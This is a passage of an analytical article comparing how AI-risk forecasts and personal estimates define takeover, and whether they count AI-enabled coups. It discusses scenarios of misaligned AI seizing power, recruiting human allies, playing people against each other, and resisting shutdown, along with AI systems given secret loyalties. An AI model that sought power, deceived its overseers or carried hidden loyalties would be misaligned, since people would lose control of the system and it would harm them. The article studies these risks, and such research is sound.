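In one of his scenarios, AI systems kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people while taking over, then leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources, which could still support a very large population. In another, AI systems gain control of an AI company, partner with a powerful country and end up effectively controlling that country, without ever having a good reason to kill huge numbers of people. Humanity loses control of its future in both scenarios, but neither meets the definition.

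Greenblatt added that totalitarian lock-in probably wouldn't cause economic collapse or a tiny population either. A definition that excludes most of the AI takeovers he expects would therefore also exclude nearly all human takeovers.

Rosenberg replied that the definition seemed to have captured much of the risk for the concerned participants. Their median of 20% gives this some support, but the institute had recruited people it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Someone who was very worried about AI but shared Greenblatt's view that most takeovers leave many survivors could have put that risk too low to seem like a good candidate.

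Rosenberg also pointed to a question with a lower threshold, which asked whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%, which is good evidence that they weren't just disagreeing about whether a few people in remote places would survive. The question provides little evidence about takeovers in which hardly anyone dies, because it still counted deaths.

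### Death thresholds favour one kind of takeover

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt expects a misaligned AI takeover to kill a large fraction of humanity but thinks literal extinction is unlikely. If he is right, many misaligned takeovers would meet the tournament's 10% threshold, but most would not meet its extinction threshold.

He also argues that moderate disagreements about the death toll shouldn't change what people do. For example, it probably makes little difference whether someone expects a misaligned takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%. That makes sense when deciding whether to prevent a takeover, since either outcome would be appalling. But the death toll matters when interpreting a forecast, because it determines whether the takeover counts at all.

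A human takeover could easily kill far fewer people. The head of state in case 2 wants to end elections, and may need to kill only those who resist, or nobody if the robots are frightening enough. A death threshold would exclude most human takeovers but include many misaligned ones. Suppose both kinds were equally likely, and that half of misaligned takeovers but only one in twenty human takeovers killed more than 10% of humanity. Ten misaligned takeovers would then count for every human one. A reader could conclude that forecasters hardly worry about dictators, although the forecasters had almost no way to express that worry in their answers.

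### When AI is in charge

Some participants in the 2023 project wanted to discuss AI takeover directly, so the institute asked when, if ever, they would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The statement added that AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

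This question has no death threshold, so a takeover by AI systems counts even if no one dies. An AI-enabled human takeover doesn't count if the ruler stays in control. In case 2, the head of state has displaced other humans, and the robots that replaced the soldiers have no more control over the future than the soldiers had.

The question also includes outcomes that many people would welcome. Greenblatt asked whether it covered humans who defer to AI advisers that truly represent their interests, and Rosenberg agreed that it did. He also accepted that the wording was ambiguous about cases where humans gradually merge with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its definition of AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. The answers are also dates, so they don't give a probability of a harmful takeover.

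The project's shorter-term questions also focused on AI acting independently. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 events that might change people's minds, and the team turned the most promising into 37 questions, all but one of which would resolve by about 2030. None was about a coup. One asked whether AI would change or heavily influence the result of a democratic election, but excluded cases where humans intentionally directed it, such as a candidate using an obedient AI to steal an election. Another asked whether developers would try to shut down an expensive AI system after it sought power, for instance by seizing weapons, but counted only cases where the system had sought power autonomously.

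### When misery counts

At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues ran a broader survey that comes closer to including human takeover. They asked about several bad outcomes besides extinction, including a fall in the human population to less than half its 2023 level and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale of how people evaluate their lives. Participants gave separate estimates for low well-being caused by human misuse of AI and low well-being caused directly by an AI.

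The misuse version can include case 2 without any deaths. A worldwide dictatorship would count if it made people miserable enough, and it wouldn't have to last for a million years. The concerned group's median forecast for this outcome by 2100 was 2%. The skeptics' median was 4%, which was higher than the forecasts of at least three-quarters of the concerned group.

This reversal is surprising because the skeptics gave existential catastrophe a probability more than a hundred times lower than the concerned group did. It may be partly because the outcomes were mutually exclusive, so people who expected extinction had less probability left for misery. But the concerned group's medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to only 15.5%, which would reduce a 4% forecast to about 3.4%, not 2%.

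The skeptics' general view of AI may explain more. Many of them thought AI could remain a tool, like the internet, instead of becoming an agent with its own aims. That would make a misaligned takeover much less likely, but a dictator could still use an obedient tool to take power. Someone can therefore be skeptical about existential catastrophe and still take human takeover seriously.

The 4% is not an estimate of the risk of human takeover, however. A war or a wave of AI-assisted crime could also make people miserable, and a dictatorship that kept most people comfortable wouldn't count. People in some authoritarian countries rate their lives well above 4 out of 10. Those who fear their government may also rate their lives higher than they believe is accurate.

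Survey respondents then estimated the probability that at least one of the bad outcomes would happen in the next thousand years. The table gives the median estimate.

| Period | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The rows don't add up exactly because they are medians. Still, the two groups' forecasts over a thousand years were much closer than their forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100, which had medians of 20% and 0.12%.

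Both the longer period and the broader list of outcomes contributed to this. For the period before 2100, the broader list reduced the ratio between the groups from more than 160 to less than 5, although the difference in percentage points grew from about 20 to 27. Extending the period then brought the totals within 10 points, because the skeptics expected most of the risk to come after 2100. The combined list includes misery due to misuse, so some of the 30% and 40% may be for human takeover, but participants didn't say how much.

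### LEAP and the speed of progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the panel's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. This wave kept the 10% death threshold from the 2022 tournament, but participants gave separate forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow-progress scenario and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

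| AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 2% and 10% figures are median expert forecasts. Each assumes that a particular scenario comes true, so neither is an overall probability.

The institute describes the event as "AI-related" in some places and as "directly caused by AI" in another. The difference affects whether deliberate human use of AI counts. A plague that terrorists design with AI is clearly AI-related, but one could argue that the terrorists, not the AI, directly caused it. A takeover that turned into a world war would raise the same problem.

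The panel's explanations suggest that people did see AI's role differently. The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, and under rapid progress the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Those who gave AI a higher share argued, much as Blake had, that it was becoming part of every route to catastrophe. Others thought the main non-AI dangers would remain substantial on their own.

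A much lower threshold includes some coups, but also many other events. The panel also forecast whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. A coup in which robot soldiers killed 50 protesters could count. But forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems, so the 62% would mostly reflect events other than coups even if every forecaster had included them.

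### Two more authoritarian states

The LEAP question closest to human takeover is about political systems instead of deaths. It asks how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will classify as authoritarian. The index currently puts China and Russia in this category. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert expected the number to stay about the same through 2040. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that it would reach at least four, meaning that two of today's eight largest democracies had become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that it would reach at least five.

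An outside organisation publishes the classification, so this question is much easier to check than one about dystopia. But as the Forecasting Research Institute describes it, the question counts authoritarian states regardless of what made them authoritarian. Forecasters assume rapid AI progress, but it doesn't have to be the cause. A country would still count if it elected a leader who packed the courts and jailed journalists with no help from AI.

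The 25% also doesn't measure the effect of AI. Estimating that effect would require the chance of reaching four under slow progress, or at least without the assumption of rapid progress. An expert who expects the number to stay at two could still give a 15% chance that it reaches four, in which case rapid progress would have added only 10 points. Some forecasters argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression, so they probably thought it raised the chance somewhat.

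The question also misses some of the most important takeovers. If a president used AI to seize permanent control of the United States and no other country changed, the number would rise from two to three, and the 25% wouldn't cover that outcome. If the leaders of China or Russia used AI to make their rule permanent, the number wouldn't change at all. The classification also doesn't require a regime to be permanent, so one that fell in 2041 could count while it lasted.

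### The test cases under each definition

The table applies each definition to the five cases. It assumes that a case meets the question's rule about AI's role.

| Definition | 1. AI systems seize power | 2. Head of state ends elections | 3. Executives hide loyalties | 4. Ruler becomes a figurehead | 5. Weapon kills most people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years (2022 and LEAP) | If it kills enough people | Only if it kills enough people | As in case 2 | If it kills enough people | Yes, if the deaths are quick enough |
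| Fewer than 5,000 people survive (2022) | Only if nearly everyone dies | No | No | Only if the AI systems later kill nearly everyone | Only if nearly everyone dies |
| Extinction or million-year collapse (2023) | Only with extinction or collapse | Almost never | Almost never | Only with extinction or collapse | Only with extinction or collapse |
| AI displaces humans (2023) | Yes | No | No | Yes, if it spreads worldwide | No |
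| Population halves or well-being falls below 4 out of 10 (2023) | If either happens | If either happens | If either happens | If either happens | Yes |
| At least four authoritarian states among the ten largest economies (LEAP) | Unclear | Only if it affects enough countries | As in case 2, if the index detects it | As in case 2 | No |

Whether an event counts under these definitions depends heavily on how many people it kills. The attack in case 5 meets the 10% threshold, although the group behind the weapon neither seeks nor gains power. Case 2 would usually fall short of that threshold, even if one person ended up ruling the world.

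The Democracy Index might also fail to reflect the takeover in Case 3. The country's score will fall if the executives abolish elections and rule openly, but they could instead leave the president and legislature in place and use their hidden influence over the government's AI systems to control every important decision. Elections and newspapers might continue much as before, and outside experts might not notice that the elected government had lost power.

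The displacement question counts case 4 once the AI systems control the whole world, but the answers don't distinguish it from case 1. A forecaster who expected AI to displace humans by 2045 could have been imagining rogue systems that nobody had given a role in government, or a series of ambitious rulers who each trusted their AI too much.

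## Which scenarios do published personal estimates of AI risk include?

A published personal estimate of AI risk doesn't have to answer a question that a referee can settle in 2100, so it doesn't have to depend on a death toll. There is also room to explain in full what the number covers. Some researchers have done this, while others have given a percentage in an interview without explaining it. The most careful estimate largely excludes human takeover. The more loosely an estimate is worded, the harder it is to tell whether human takeover is included.

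### Six premises and a product

The most tightly defined estimate is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and can predict what gaining power over people would allow them to do. Carlsmith divides the route from such systems to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

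| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
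| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that involve power-seeking AI but in which one of the premises is false, such as when somebody deploys a dangerous system by accident. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but gave no new probabilities for the individual premises. He regards these numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%.

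The first two premises are about whether people will build such systems. If both were certain, Carlsmith's probabilities for the other four would multiply to about 10%, even if his views about alignment stayed the same. An old estimate with a fixed end date can therefore be lower than a new one just because AI has improved faster than the old estimate's author expected.

### Whose intentions count?

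A worldwide dictatorship could satisfy premise 5, because "almost all of humanity" allows exceptions for a ruler and a few friends. But premises 3 and 4 exclude it. They require that problems with AI systems' own objectives lead the systems to seek power in ways their designers didn't intend.

Carlsmith distinguishes alignment from the much broader problem of making AI go well, and he notes that designers may have bad intentions. In his example, a paperclip maximiser called Bob builds another called Fred. If Fred keeps trying to make as many paperclips as possible, Fred is fully aligned with Bob, even if Fred's efforts kill Bob. By the same standard, a robot army that ends elections is aligned with a tyrant who built it to do so.

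Carlsmith treats lying, stealing money, resisting shutdown and harming humans as generally "unintended". A coup could involve all of these, so this seems to imply that an AI helping with one would be behaving in unintended ways. But the assumption is about what designers usually want, and it makes little sense for a designer who built the system in order to seize power.

Case 2, in which a head of state uses obedient weapons to end elections, is less clear if someone else designed the weapons. Suppose a contractor trained them to obey both the law and the commander, as in one of the scenarios from Davidson and colleagues, and never considered an order to close the legislature. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that designers' intentions may not cover every situation, and suggests that it may then be better to ask whether the behaviour "would be unwanted". The contractor might well say that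 it would. Carlsmith's estimate probably still excludes Case 2, because it concerns AI systems that actively try to gain or keep power, and these weapons are only winning it for someone else.

In case 3, company executives secretly make AI systems loyal to them, and the government then deploys those systems. Rob Bensinger's 2021 question is about what deployers want, so it probably includes the resulting coup, but Carlsmith asks about what designers intend. The coup doesn't count under his definition if the executives are the designers, because the systems are working as intended, though it might count if the designers are engineers who knew nothing about the plot.

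Case 4 counts if the AI systems behind the figurehead end up controlling almost everyone, whether or not the designers foresaw the danger. If designers think a system will probably seek power against their wishes but deploy it anyway, Carlsmith classifies the result as unintended, though he admits that classifying it this way "isn't particularly principled".

The 5% therefore includes some events that look like human takeovers. Carlsmith lists empowering political candidates, corporations, dictators and terrorists among the ways a misaligned system could increase its influence. A dictatorship counts only if the AI is using the dictator, so the estimate excludes dictators who use AI as a tool.

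Carlsmith's estimates also imply a 31% chance of a world in which people using AI to seize power would be a serious danger. He gives 52% to the first two premises together and, if they hold, 60% to premise 3 being false. In that world, AI is very capable, there are strong reasons to use it, and keeping it from seeking power for itself is not very difficult, so a would-be dictator could find it useful. Carlsmith doesn't estimate what people would do in such a world. That is reasonable in a paper about misaligned AI, but it means the 5% is not an estimate of total AI risk.

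### Where does Ord put an AI-backed dictatorship?

Toby Ord's estimates in *The precipice* (2020) cover every kind of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. They include the "unrecoverable dystopia" that the Forecasting Research Institute left out of its own definition, so a worldwide dictatorship that is terrible enough and never ends should be somewhere in his figures.

Ord puts the total risk at one in six, according to *Critical Review of The Precipice*. Four categories account for nearly all of it:

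| Category | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |

An AI-backed dictatorship fits best in the last category. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a blog post, lists dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments under it. Shortform, which publishes book summaries, says that Ord's dystopias include "enforced" ones, in which a small totalitarian regime rules people who don't want it. Such a regime could use AI to help suppress dissent. Apart from its global scale, this scenario is very close to case 2.

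But the book's section on AI also mentions misuse. *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, a LessWrong post, reproduces the section in full. Ord writes that he focused on AI systems seizing control because he finds that the most plausible existential risk from AI. He then names two other threats, a slow slide into a future controlled by AI and "deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI systems", and adds that experts disagree about which threat is the greatest. No other category in the table mentions AI, so a reader could assume that the 1 in 10 includes all three threats.

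*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* distinguishes five kinds of AI catastrophe, one of which involves systems that faithfully serve a "malicious or power-hungry actor". It leaves open whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate covers all five or only some, with the rest either judged negligible or not estimated. The post suggests that at least four of the five, including the one with the power-hungry actor, probably contribute substantially to existential risk. If so, an estimate that left some of these out would understate the overall risk from AI.

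Ord's later comments favour the narrow reading. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, he described the scenario he had focused on in the book as the classical one, in which AI agents outmanoeuvre humans. That description does not fit an obedient AI tool used by a dictator.

If Ord counted human takeover under "other", it can account for at most 2%, a figure that also covers aliens and nanotechnology. If he counted it under AI, it could account for several times as much. He may also never have assigned a probability to deliberate misuse of AI, in which case much of the risk of human takeover is missing from the table. Ord warns that each estimate could easily be off by a factor of three, so the right figure for "other" might be 6%.

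In the AI section, Ord writes that after an AI takeover, humanity's fate would depend on the choices "a small number of people" had made when they built the winning system. The phrase could mislead a reader looking for human rulers, because these people chose the system's goals, perhaps carelessly, but no longer control it. The passage describes case 1, or case 4 if they had hoped to rule.

The table also leaves out a dictatorship confined to one country. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, a Nautilus article adapted from the book, Ord lists AI "supporting oppressive surveillance" as a serious concern alongside unemployment and discrimination, then turns to risks "on the largest scale". Case 5 probably belongs under engineered pandemics if the weapon is a virus and the survivors never recover. When Ord discussed bad actors who use language models to make pathogens in the 2024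 talk, he did so under pandemics, not AI.

That talk gave no new probabilities. Ord explained that the original ones were heavily rounded and that none had moved very far. He called the picture for AI mixed, because governments were taking the risk more seriously but the largest technology companies had begun to race each other. The leading systems had also changed from game-playing agents to language models, which don't inherently pursue goals, so the classical scenario no longer applied directly. That last change is less reassuring about human takeover, since a dictator would want a system with no aims of its own.

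### Christiano's separate answers

Paul Christiano, whose essay *What failure looks like* supplied two of the scenarios in the 2020 survey, avoided some of this ambiguity in 2023 by answering several questions separately. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI (AI that makes human labour obsolete) at 20%, and the chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within those ten years at 46%. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces these numbers.

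The 46% has these parts:

| Part | Probability | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% | 1 and 4 |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter ones that they build do | 7% | 1 and 4, at a later stage |
| Most people die for another reason, such as war or terrorism | 9% | 5 |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way during rapid technological change | 15% | 2 and 3 |

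Christiano's examples for the last row are "driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia, making unwise commitments". A permanent world dictator fits the second example, so this estimate includes human takeover, separately from misaligned takeover. Human takeover can account for at most 15%, unless the ruler comes to power in a war that kills most people, which would count in the row above. It is impossible to tell how much of the 15% Christiano meant for dictators rather than collective madness or foolish promises.

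Christiano's estimate of the chance that AI takes over is 22%, so quoting the 46% for that event more than doubles his figure. The 22% is too low to quote as his estimate of AI risk overall, because it leaves out everything that people might do with AI that obeys them.

A reader commenting on the same page thinks some futures are neither "good" nor "irreversibly messed up". The commenter's example is a future in which AI keeps a single immortal human in power. That future isn't good, but whether it is irreversibly bad depends on one person's psychology, because the ruler might relent after a thousand years. If Christiano applied the word "irreversibly" strictly, his 46% leaves out dictatorships that last for centuries and then end. The ten-year limit could also exclude a ruler who takes power slowly.

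Christiano asked people not to rely on these numbers. He said they had about half a significant figure, and that he might put a probability at 50% one day and at 33% or 66% the next. Only the 15% for takeover by systems that humans build had much to do with his own work, and he especially discouraged deferring to the rest. He had thought only in passing about some of them, such as the 15% that includes dictators.

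### What "takeover" meant in 2026

In November 2026 Christiano gave a much more alarming estimate at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he told the audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even then. In an interview a few days later (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down much.

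Christiano's 22% and his newer coin-flip estimate rest on different assumptions, so they don't show that his estimate has risen to 50%. The 22% allowed for realistic efforts to prevent a takeover, while the coin flip assumes development at full speed. In 2023 he also put the chance of takeover by systems that humans build at around 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it. That estimate is a better comparison for the coin flip, though an imperfect one, since a developer can move at full speed and still do some safety work. The timing has clearly changed, because the new figure covers only three years.

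Christiano defined his terms this time. According to Wells, AI systems in a takeover pursue goals and "call the shots", as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, whether "you or me or Donald Trump", would have no more success than an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

This definition excludes case 2, because the head of state gives the orders and could stop the weapons at any time. It also excludes case 3, because the executives give the orders and can stop the systems. Someone who applied only the second half of the definition would count case 3 as an AI takeover, since the president can't stop the systems. Case 4 does count, because even the ruler has lost the ability to stop them. But nobody could distinguish case 2 from case 4 until the ruler gave an order that the systems would not follow.

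In a lecture reported by Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said that an AI system that wanted to undermine human control could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut the system down, he expects that a person on the street couldn't tell whether AI was causing the problem or whether a government or technology company was abusing AI. A misaligned takeover might therefore look like a human one, and vice versa. A precise definition makes clear what a forecaster means, but people living through a takeover might still be unable to apply it.

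Headlines can also make it harder to tell which scenarios an estimate includes. In *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, Gibbs (2026) quotes Christiano's remark that an "AI accident" is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. "Accident" fits the traditional division between accidents and misuse, and it excludes a deliberate coup. The title of the interview with Patel refers to "AIs that can overthrow the government", which describes an ability without specifying who would use it. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that AI this powerful could exist within a year if nobody slows down. A president or chief executive who controlled such a system would have the means for case 2 or case 3. This estimate is therefore also relevant to human takeover, unlike the 10% for AI takeover.

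The table shows which of the five cases these estimates include, assuming that each takeover spreads worldwide and lasts, and that the survivors in case 5 never recover.

| Case | Carlsmith, about 5% | Ord, 1 in 10 | Christiano, 22% (2023) | Christiano, 46% (2023) | Christiano's "takeover" (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI systems seize power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Head of state ends elections | Probably not | Unclear, but a better fit for "other" | No | Yes, if irreversible | No |
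| 3. Executives hide loyalties | Probably not | As in case 2 | Probably not | Yes, if irreversible | No |
| 4. Ruler becomes a figurehead | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Weapon kills most people | No | Probably not | No | Yes | No |

### P(doom)

Many people give a single "p(doom)", or probability of doom, without defining doom. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists several such figures after a remark about the risk of human extinction. They range from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone.

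Not all of the post's estimates are of extinction. The 5% to 10% for machine-learning researchers comes from Katja Grace's survey, whose questions also covered permanent disempowerment of the human species. Karnofsky's 50% is for what the post calls a "somewhat related question". The post lists Christiano at 10% to 20%, which is close to his 2023 figures for takeover and for mass death but far below his 46%. Some of these numbers could include a dictator who keeps the population alive, although the remark about extinction, taken literally, would rule that out.

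Company leaders' figures can be vaguer still. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of things going catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%, and people often repeat the range without saying which causes it combines. Read literally, it could include outcomes in which nobody dies and no AI disobeys. A coup in a major power could count even if it never spread, which would make this the only estimate here that includes case 2 exactly as described. Another reader could take the same words to mean only rogue AI.

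When someone publishes an extinction estimate alongside a p(doom), the two figures can limit the probability left for a permanent dictatorship, even if the person never mentions one. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. If all of that extinction counts as doom, at most about three percentage points of his p(doom) remain for everything else, including extinction after 2050 and any permanent dictatorship.

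Estimates are even more useful when they separate AI that disobeys from AI that people use to do harm. One blogger defines p(doom) as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and puts it at 2.6%. The blogger also sees about an 8% chance that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. Quoting only the 2.6% would leave out roughly three-quarters of the risk the blogger sees. The 8% doesn't isolate human takeover, because it also has to cover engineered plagues and wars.

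## How likely do researchers of AI-enabled human takeover think it is?

Researchers of AI-enabled human takeover rarely estimate how likely it is. Most of the published figures come from Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, the first author of *AI-Enabled Coups*. In 2025 he estimated the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%. Other researchers mostly describe the risk in words, and they disagree about whether a human takeover would make an AI takeover less likely.

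### Davidson's 10%

Early in 2025, Rob Wiblin of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked Davidson how likely it was that a tiny group would seize control of the United States. Davidson declined to give a percentage, saying any number would be made up, but wasn't confident that the chance was below 1%. Wiblin thought it was "a fair bit higher". The two had agreed to assume that developers had largely solved alignment, so their rough answers may apply only to a world where AI systems do what people tell them.

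By July Davidson was willing to guess at the risk of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years, which Gus Docker asked him about in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025). He guessed 10% for the United States, and about 2% if he ignored AI and considered only existing political trends, according to the transcript in Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Docker had asked only about AI-enabled coups, so the 10% might not include other kinds. The 8-point difference between the two guesses is the risk that AI adds only if the 10% covers every kind of coup.

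Davidson gave no figure for the next five years. He would see no risk in that period if AI couldn't speed up AI research, but he couldn't rule out a very fast sequence: automated research within three years, superintelligent AI under a few people's control within four years, and a takeover a year after that. He also expects the danger to pass, because he thinks a coup that most people oppose could become impossible once governments and armies run on AI systems built to preserve a balance of power. Spreading his 10% evenly over 30 years, at a third of a percentage point a year, would therefore misrepresent his view.

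In August, on episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he repeated the 10% estimate for the United States without a time limit. He called it "very made up" and said it was roughly the same as his figure for AI takeover.

He also explained how he reached 10%. Several of the conditions seem fairly likely to him: few companies will develop superintelligent AI, their chief executives face few effective checks, and those executives will want at least a little more power. He then suggested that two further steps might each have a 40% chance: somebody does something egregious, such as planting a secret loyalty, before the world has put safeguards in place, and the plan works. Together, those two steps have a 16% chance, so a total of 10% implies a chance of about 60% for everything else combined.

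Davidson thinks a company's plan might prove impossible to carry out. He doesn't expect a general-purpose model to control every drone directly, so the model would have to help build hundreds of specialised military systems and keep all of them under the plotters' control, while contractors and security staff checked the designs for foreign sabotage.

While answering, Davidson wondered whether 10% was too low, because company leaders and the head of state each have their own route to power and perhaps he should add the two risks. His example of an egregious step, the secret loyalty, applies mainly to company leaders. A president could instead push openly for AI systems that obey the president, so the 10% may leave out some of the risk from a head of state.

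Davidson's 10% is also less comparable to the figure for AI takeover than it looks, because it covers a coup in the United States alone, while people usually imagine an AI takeover as worldwide. He thinks China and Russia are at "very large risk" of an executive coup, in which a head of state removes the remaining checks on their own power, because their leaders are already at least halfway there. He gave no number for either country, but the chance of an AI-enabled takeover in at least one major power must be well above 10%.

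### Other figures

Forecasts about American democracy can be mistaken for estimates of AI-enabled takeover. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* lists several from October 2025, including a 3% chance that Donald Trump stays in power beyond 2028 and a 25% chance, from the forecasting site Metaculus, that the United States won't be a democracy by 2030. Neither forecast singles out AI. The 25% is far above Davidson's 2% for a much longer period, most likely because a country can stop qualifying as a democracy without anyone seizing lasting control of it.

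An older estimate, also not built around AI, comes from a 2008 essay by the economist Bryan Caplan. He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't shrink, and at 25% if only one country was left.

The highest figure, about 40%, comes from a commenter in an online debate about gradual disempowerment, the idea that humans could slowly lose influence as AI takes over their economic and political roles. It covers a broad group of outcomes that includes gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy. The 40% isn't an estimate of human takeover alone, because gradual disempowerment can end with AI systems in charge. The same commenter put the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI at about 10%, assuming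 developers take precautions.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | Totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years | Emerges within a thousand years | 5% |
| Davidson, early 2025 | Tiny group seizes control of the US, perhaps assuming alignment is solved | Not stated | Not confident it is below 1% |
| Wiblin, early 2025 | As above | Not stated | "A fair bit higher than 1%" |
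| Davidson, July 2025 | AI-enabled coup in the US | 30 years | About 10% |
| Davidson, August 2025 | AI-enabled coup in the US | Not stated | About 10% |
| Online commenter | Gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration or loss of democracy | Not stated | About 40% |

Davidson at first declined to answer and later said 10%. This doesn't show that he became more worried, because 10% is consistent with his earlier doubt that the risk was below 1%. He has also said that a takeover probably won't happen, because power is widely distributed today, nearly everyone has an interest in keeping it that way, and people can see the danger coming.

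### Estimates in words

Most researchers have compared the risk with other risks rather than giving a probability. In the post that introduced their report, Davidson and colleagues called AI-enabled coups "comparable in importance to AI takeover" but much more neglected. Importance depends on severity as well as likelihood, so this doesn't imply that they think the two are similarly likely.

Rose Hadshar, another of the report's authors, writes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that the probability is "high enough to be very concerning". Hadshar considers some of the causes, such as AI replacing human workers, "decently likely". The only related forecast is about one ingredient of a coup. Metaculus forecasters gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030.

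Even if Hadshar had given a percentage, it wouldn't have been directly comparable with Davidson's. The profile is about a small number of people gaining the power to make all the important decisions about the future. Seizing one government, even the most powerful, would be a step towards that but wouldn't be enough. But Hadshar also includes routes that need no coup, such as a company becoming richer than the rest of the world combined.

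In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar describes the profile as one of the only write-ups of the overall risk. That scarcity helps to explain why there are so few numerical estimates. Researchers in this small field also disagree about the basics. Hadshar said in a later interview with 80,000 Hours that some people find power grabs far-fetched, while others feel sure they are the most important part of the problem.

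Many arguments also begin by assuming that AI obeys. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* describes the danger in a scenario where "the alignment problem gets solved". A probability estimated from such an argument would be conditional on that assumption. If the chance of a human takeover were 15% given solved alignment, and the chance of solving alignment were 60%, takeovers in that scenario would contribute only 9 percentage points to the overall risk.

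The debate still included few numerical estimates by 2026. One forum post argued that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws on its own, made some kinds of coup more plausible because fewer people would need to take part, but it gave no estimate of how much more plausible.

### Would a human takeover prevent an AI takeover?

Davidson and colleagues also argued that coups would deserve attention even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on preventing them. A commenter objected that, in that case, a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen to humanity. The commenter reasoned that much of the risk of AI takeover comes from competitors racing to build powerful systems, so a ruler who ended the race could prevent something ten times worse.

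This argument is easier to check with numbers. Suppose that AI systems would take over in 20 of 100 possible futures if no human ever did. Suppose also that people seize power in 10 of the 100, and are equally likely to do so whether or not an AI takeover was coming. These numbers and those in the next two trees are illustrative.

- **10 futures:** people take over, and no AI takeover follows.
- **90 futures:** no human takeover happens.
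  - **18 futures:** AI systems take over.
  - **72 futures:** nobody takes over.

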